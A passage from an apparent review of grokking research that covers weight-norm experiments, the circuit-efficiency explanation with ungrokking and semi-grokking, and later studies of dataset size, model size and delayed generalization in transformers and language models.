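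| Norm held at | Multiple of the usual grokking norm | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

If ρ is the multiple, the time to grok was proportional to e^(kρ), with k about 7.5, so each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubled the time. This pattern held up to ρ = 1.25, above which the time grew more slowly. A similar k fitted the results for four different moduli. By comparison, an eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time by a factor of only about two.

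The experiment supports the central causal claim of *Omnigrok*, that a high norm delays generalization, but it corrects the idea that the network must reach w_c before it can generalize. The norm of 55 is the value that weight decay has produced by the time the network generalizes. The result also casts doubt on the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve. At ρ = 1.30, no network had grokked by step 20,000, so a test at that point would have shown a high loss that more training would have removed. Part of the U may therefore be due to the length of each fixed-norm run. Truong and colleagues did not test norms above 1.30 times the usual value, and a true upper limit may exist there.

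The exponential law is consistent with the logarithmic formula because the law describes how long generalization takes when the norm cannot decrease, while the formula estimates how long weight decay takes to reduce the norm.

The starting norm mattered less than the norm during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still summarizes *Omnigrok* as showing that the norm at initialization can induce or eliminate grokking. In the networks of Truong and colleagues, a low starting norm did not speed up generalization, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Rescaling the weights once after memorization also had little effect. These results suggest that holding the norm at 0.8 did more to remove grokking in the *Omnigrok* transformer than starting it there.

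Normalization layers, which are standard in large transformers, weaken the link between weight norm and delay. They rescale the signals inside a network, so scaling the weights before them has little effect on what the network computes. In a one-layer transformer with these layers, the total norm at grokking varied from run to run, and holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed grokking at most about twofold. When Truong and colleagues removed the layers, the exponential law returned and was about twice as steep. Raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times its usual value then increased the time to grokking from 718 steps to about 74,000. They conclude that the weight norm controls the delay only where it sets the scale of the network's outputs.

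A follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), kept the weight norm fixed and scaled the logits by a constant factor. Under cross-entropy loss, logit size accounted for most of the delay that a high norm causes. Large logits on the training examples push the loss toward zero, which leaves almost no gradient to improve the solution.

Matching the weight norms of a run that generalized, throughout training, is not enough to make another network generalize. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a training term that rewarded networks for internal representations that reflected the structure of the task. The term raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, which should have greatly delayed generalization. Some runs stalled, but the fastest generalized 2.75 times as quickly as the same network without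 the term. Fifteen ordinary networks were then forced through the same sequences of norms, starting from the same weights and using the same training examples. None generalized, including the one that followed the norms of a run that had grokked in half the usual time.

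## How efficient circuits displace memorization

Matching another network's weight norms is not enough to make a network generalize, so how it divides its norm among its circuits must also matter. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain grokking as a transfer of norm from a memorizing circuit to a generalizing circuit that uses it more efficiently. This explanation led them to look for two behaviors that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported: grokked networks that return to memorizing, and delayed generalization that stops partway.

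### Why training favors the efficient circuit

Cross-entropy loss rewards large logits and weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favors efficient circuits, which produce large logits from a small norm. Suppose a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both answer every training example correctly, but the generalizing one needs half the norm for the same logits. The network can then keep its training logits and lower its penalty by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one. Test accuracy rises once the generalizing circuit outweighs the memorizing circuit's wrong answers on unseen examples.

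This explanation requires that a generalizing circuit exist, that it be more efficient than the memorizing circuit, and that the network learn it more slowly. If the network didn't learn it more slowly, it would generalize from the start.

Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these ingredients are enough. Each circuit in it is a fixed lookup table. The generalizing table is right on both training and test examples, while the memorizing table is right on training examples and confidently wrong on test examples. Training adjusts only the strengths of the two tables, w_G and w_M. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and the gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a circuit whose numbers both start near zero grows slowly at first. The memorizing circuit's numbers started at 0 and 1, and the generalizing circuit's started at 0 and 0.005.

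The simulation grokked when the generalizing circuit had a norm of 1 and the memorizing circuit had a norm of 2. The generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing circuit, while the total norm fell. When the generalizing circuit's norm was 4 instead, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss and the delay disappeared.

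### How the norm is divided

Let P be the norm that a circuit needs at strength 1. At strength w it needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P, where κ describes how fast a network's output grows with its weights. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. With three layers, for example, doubling the output takes only 26 percent more norm. Training minimizes

training loss + (γ/2)[(w_G^(1/κ) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) P_M)²]

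The two circuits produce identical logits on the training examples, so the training loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Moving a little strength from one circuit to the other leaves it unchanged. At the best division, a little extra strength must therefore cost the same in either circuit. That cost is proportional to w^(2/κ − 1)P². For κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation, the exponent is 2/3, and setting the two costs equal gives

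w proportional to P⁻³

For any κ below 2, a circuit's strength w is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is its parameter norm. At κ = 1.2, a generalizing circuit with norm 1 gets 2³ = 8 times the strength of a memorizing circuit with norm 2. The less efficient circuit always keeps some strength, because the first small amount adds almost nothing to the weight decay penalty.

If κ is 2 or more, the weight penalty for each extra unit of strength does not rise as a circuit grows, so the total penalty is lowest when all the weight is in the most efficient circuit, even if its advantage is slight. The formula seems to put any network with two or more layers in this category, but Varma and colleagues designed the simulation for simplicity and do not claim that it describes a transformer quantitatively. Their theory does not settle whether real networks mix circuits or use only one.

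### The critical dataset size

The generalizing circuit's advantage depends on how much data there is to memorize. The memorizing circuit needs more weight norm for each new training example because it has to store one more answer. The generalizing circuit needs no extra norm because it already gives the right answer. Memorization should therefore be more efficient for a handful of examples, but generalization should overtake it as the dataset grows. The two circuits are equally efficient at the critical dataset size.

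The critical dataset size separates networks that need more training time from those that will never generalize. Weight decay favors the generalizing circuit above this size, however slowly it grows, and memorization below it. Changing the strength of weight decay, γ, should not change the critical size, because γ scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a dataset smaller than the critical size, training should favor memorization again and test accuracy should collapse. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. It is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill during further training. Catastrophic forgetting usually involves training on new examples, but ungrokking only requires removing some of the old ones.

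Near the critical dataset size, a network that combines the memorizing and generalizing circuits should reach middling test accuracy after a delay, which is called semi-grokking. A network that relies on only one of these circuits would either grok fully or not at all. The theory therefore allowed semi-grokking but did not imply it.

### Four tests on modular addition

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To measure the efficiency of memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers, which contain no rule to learn. To measure generalization alone, they used large training sets and checked that the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95 percent of the size of the logits. As predicted, the weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in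 the generalizing ones. Results varied considerably with the random starting weights, and at the extremes some memorizing circuits were more efficient than generalizing ones.

To test for ungrokking, the team trained networks on the full table of sums and then continued training on a small subset. Final test accuracy was high for larger subsets but dropped sharply to near zero for smaller ones. The curves for different γ almost coincided, which confirmed the third prediction. The team also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks, usually at a subset size that did not depend on γ. This can hold only while γ is small enough for the network to fit its training set.

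Semi-grokking was harder to demonstrate because networks take an extremely long time to generalize near the critical size, and that size varies with the starting weights. The team trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six showed clear semi-grokking when training ended. In one case of semi-grokking, test accuracy settled at 83 percent. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 percent as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

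Varma and colleagues suspect that such a network finds a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. They guess that many semi-grokking networks would have grokked fully with more training. If so, some of the six cases were pauses before full grokking rather than the stable balance the theory describes. The ungrokking experiments give better evidence for a stable mixture, since networks in those experiments also settled at middling accuracy for intermediate dataset sizes.

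### What the theory leaves unexplained

The two new behaviors imply different critical sizes. Networks semi-grokked to about 70 percent accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but ungrokked to the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. Networks that started from a grokked solution also ended with lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Training from random weights had therefore not found the best solution, which is the only one the allocation theorem describes.

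Efficiency also changes during training, although it is fixed in the simulation. In one run, the logits of both circuits rose between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell, so both circuits seem to have become more efficient.

The theory assumes that the generalizing circuit is slow to learn and does not explain why. For images and text, Varma and colleagues suggest that the enlarged starting weights in *Omnigrok* slow its learning. That would fit with *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), which observes that known cases of grokking outside algorithmic data depend on greatly enlarged starting weights. In arithmetic, something else must slow the circuit down. Varma and colleagues also do not explain why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

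The team considers the explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. Networks can grok without weight decay, which the team says shows that the explanation is "incomplete". They speculate that gradient descent has its own bias toward efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. An additional bias of this kind would have to account for networks that grok while their weight norm rises. It would also have to explain a collapse reported in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), in which networks trained without weight decay generalized, then lost that ability after very long training on the same dataset. The collapse resembles ungrokking, except that no examples had been removed from the dataset.

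The DeepMind team is confident that circuit efficiency is "at least one part of the true explanation" for grokking when weight decay is present, but does not claim to have explained grokking fully.

### Later tests of data and model size

*When Data Falls Short* reports that one-layer transformers did not grok modular addition or subtraction when trained on 25 percent or less of the table, and treats 25 percent as the critical threshold. But these runs lasted at most 30,000 epochs, and Varma and colleagues saw full generalization with 12 percent of the table after 18 million epochs. The 25 percent figure is therefore probably the amount of data a network needs to grok within a limited time, not the amount at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

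The same experiments also produced generalization below that threshold. The researchers first trained a teacher network to grok arithmetic modulo 113. They then trained a student on arithmetic modulo 107, partly by having it imitate the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the possible answers, a method known as distillation. The student generalized from 20 percent of its table, with or without weight decay. The number of examples alone therefore cannot determine whether a network generalizes. The result does not refute the competition between circuits, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the bare answers lack.

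Song and Ye (2026) directly tested the third ingredient, slow learning, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small transformers generalized first and showed no delay. Larger ones memorized faster, and grokking began near the crossing point, the size at which memorization became faster than generalization. Across ten values of the modulus p from 97 to 139, the crossing points and the sizes at which grokking began had almost the same rank order, although grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent smaller than the crossing point.

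In Song and Ye's experiments, transformers grokked only when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set and memorized it faster than they generalized. For p = 113, half the division table contains about 43,000 bits of answers, which a transformer with about 55,000 weights could store at the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured. Yet transformers with more than enough capacity still generalized at once. Their fitted formulas predicted that no transformer of any size would grok consistently for p above about 168. There were five exceptions, the largest at p = 191, and none at the three larger values they tried. These results support the explanation of grokking as a race between memorization and generalization, but Song and Ye did not measure efficiency and do not fully explain the speed of generalization.

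More data should always increase the generalizing circuit's advantage, but it doesn't necessarily make learning faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to fill in the table of scores used to align two DNA-like strings. They generalized in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size, but on three-digit multiplication, learning sped up with more data and then leveled off. The paper suggests that small samples contain accidental patterns that help a network get started on a difficult rule. In a separate task, adding such patterns to the training data sped up learning, even though the test data did not contain them.

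So and colleagues also attached four random bits to each answer, which the network could only memorize. Memorizing them took longer as the dataset grew, consistent with memorization needing a larger weight norm for more data. But test accuracy began to rise before the network had finished memorizing, so memorization and generalization can overlap.

The threshold also depends on the task. In a transformer with about 12,000 weights, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that the share of data needed for grokking followed the number of possible answers more closely than the structure of the task. Circuit efficiency predicts that a threshold exists, but researchers still have to find its value by experiment.

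### When the network must learn facts as well as a rule

Unlike a network that learns modular addition, a language model must also store facts, which changes the comparison between circuits. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. It also had to combine facts, for example by identifying Barack's wife and then recalling when she was born. In one run, the transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on unseen combinations had not exceeded 9.2 percent. Its accuracy on those combinations approached 100 percent after about 50 times as many steps.

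Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers of the generalizing circuit look up the first fact to find the linking entity (Barack's wife), and the upper layers use that entity to look up the second. A memorizing circuit stores every combination separately. When the training set contains nine combinations per basic fact, the memorizing circuit has to store about 380,000 items, while the generalizing circuit needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or 80,000 items.

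Adding more combinations of the same facts increases the weight norm that memorization needs relative to generalization, and it sped up grokking. With 18 combinations per fact, the transformer reached 96.7 percent test accuracy before it had fitted its training set. Adding new entities and facts in the same proportion made no qualitative difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters, not its size. This result limits the idea of a critical dataset size but agrees with the theory behind it, because both circuits need extra norm to store new facts. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking, as the theory suggests.

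The same circuit explains why the transformer could not combine facts it had seen only on their own, even after 2 million steps. Combining them requires a second copy of the facts in the upper layers, and nothing in training encouraged the model to store one. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the findings to real-world questions by augmenting the data. It cites a ratio of about 3.6 combinations per fact for slow generalization and up to 18 for fast generalization.

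An accuracy curve alone cannot show that a generalizing circuit has taken over. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that shares weights between layers, which lets it reuse stored facts in the second step. The transformer learned to combine facts even when it had seen them only on their own, but its answers took more than a million steps to stabilize. When the researchers added training questions that used those facts in both positions, it reached the same internal solution within 300,000 steps. When they added questions that used the facts only in the second position, accuracy again rose late, but the transformer no longer found the entity linking the two facts on the way to its answer. The researchers call this "fake" grokking. They also argue that the reasoning path forms early and that grokking gradually connects more facts to it, which is a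 less dramatic change than one circuit displacing another.

### Why language models need not jump

Varma and colleagues point out that test accuracy rises suddenly only if there is a gap between the two kinds of circuit. In modular addition, memorizing circuits are learned quickly but are inefficient, generalizing circuits are learned slowly but are efficient, and the theory assumes that no circuits fall in between. If some circuits generalized to only some of the unseen examples, with intermediate speed and efficiency, the norm would move through them in stages and accuracy would rise in small steps. The long pauses near the critical size may be examples of this.

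Competition between circuits can also produce an either-or outcome when efficiency plays no part. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers either developed a particular generalizing circuit or memorized, with few cases in between. It proposes that an early lead determines which circuit the network relies on, even if the other would eventually predict better.

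A language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other skills. Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in speed and efficiency, so there is no reason to expect them all to take over at once. Efficiency is also harder to define for these circuits, because none of them fits the training data perfectly on its own. A single skill could still appear suddenly if its circuits differed in speed and efficiency by the right amount.

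Observations of a large model fit this expectation. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained only once on most of its text. Benchmark scores did not jump on all tasks at once. They improved after the model had memorized enough related text, with a longer lag for mathematics and code than for commonsense questions. When the researchers paired groups of training texts with similar test questions, each pair showed a delayed jump, which they call local grokking. But they had grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which accounts for some of the jumps' sharpness.

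Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it unclear what pretraining alone had done. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested their grammar directly, comparing sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text with sentences whose key phrase did not. For five of the six grammatical patterns that suited the method, the models reached 80 percent accuracy first on the sentences with familiar phrases. Random divisions of the sentences rarely produced so large a lag. But phrases that occur in the training text are probably more common, so they may be easier for other reasons. The lags also occurred within the first 2,000 training steps, and the experiment did not compare the efficiency of circuits.

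Newer studies of language models suggest that memorization may not come first. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that memorization and generalization emerge together, around step 5,000. In the largest models it studied, weight decay slightly favored memorization on average, whereas in the circuit-efficiency explanation it favors generalization. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a smooth shift from early generalization to later memorization.

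The memorizing and generalizing circuits may not be separate. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorized wrong answers in reasoning tasks, and found that the generalizing circuits appeared to be parts of the memorizing ones. A model that memorizes by building on its general solution cannot reduce its weight norm the way the transformers did in modular addition, by discarding the memorizing circuit and keeping the generalizing one.
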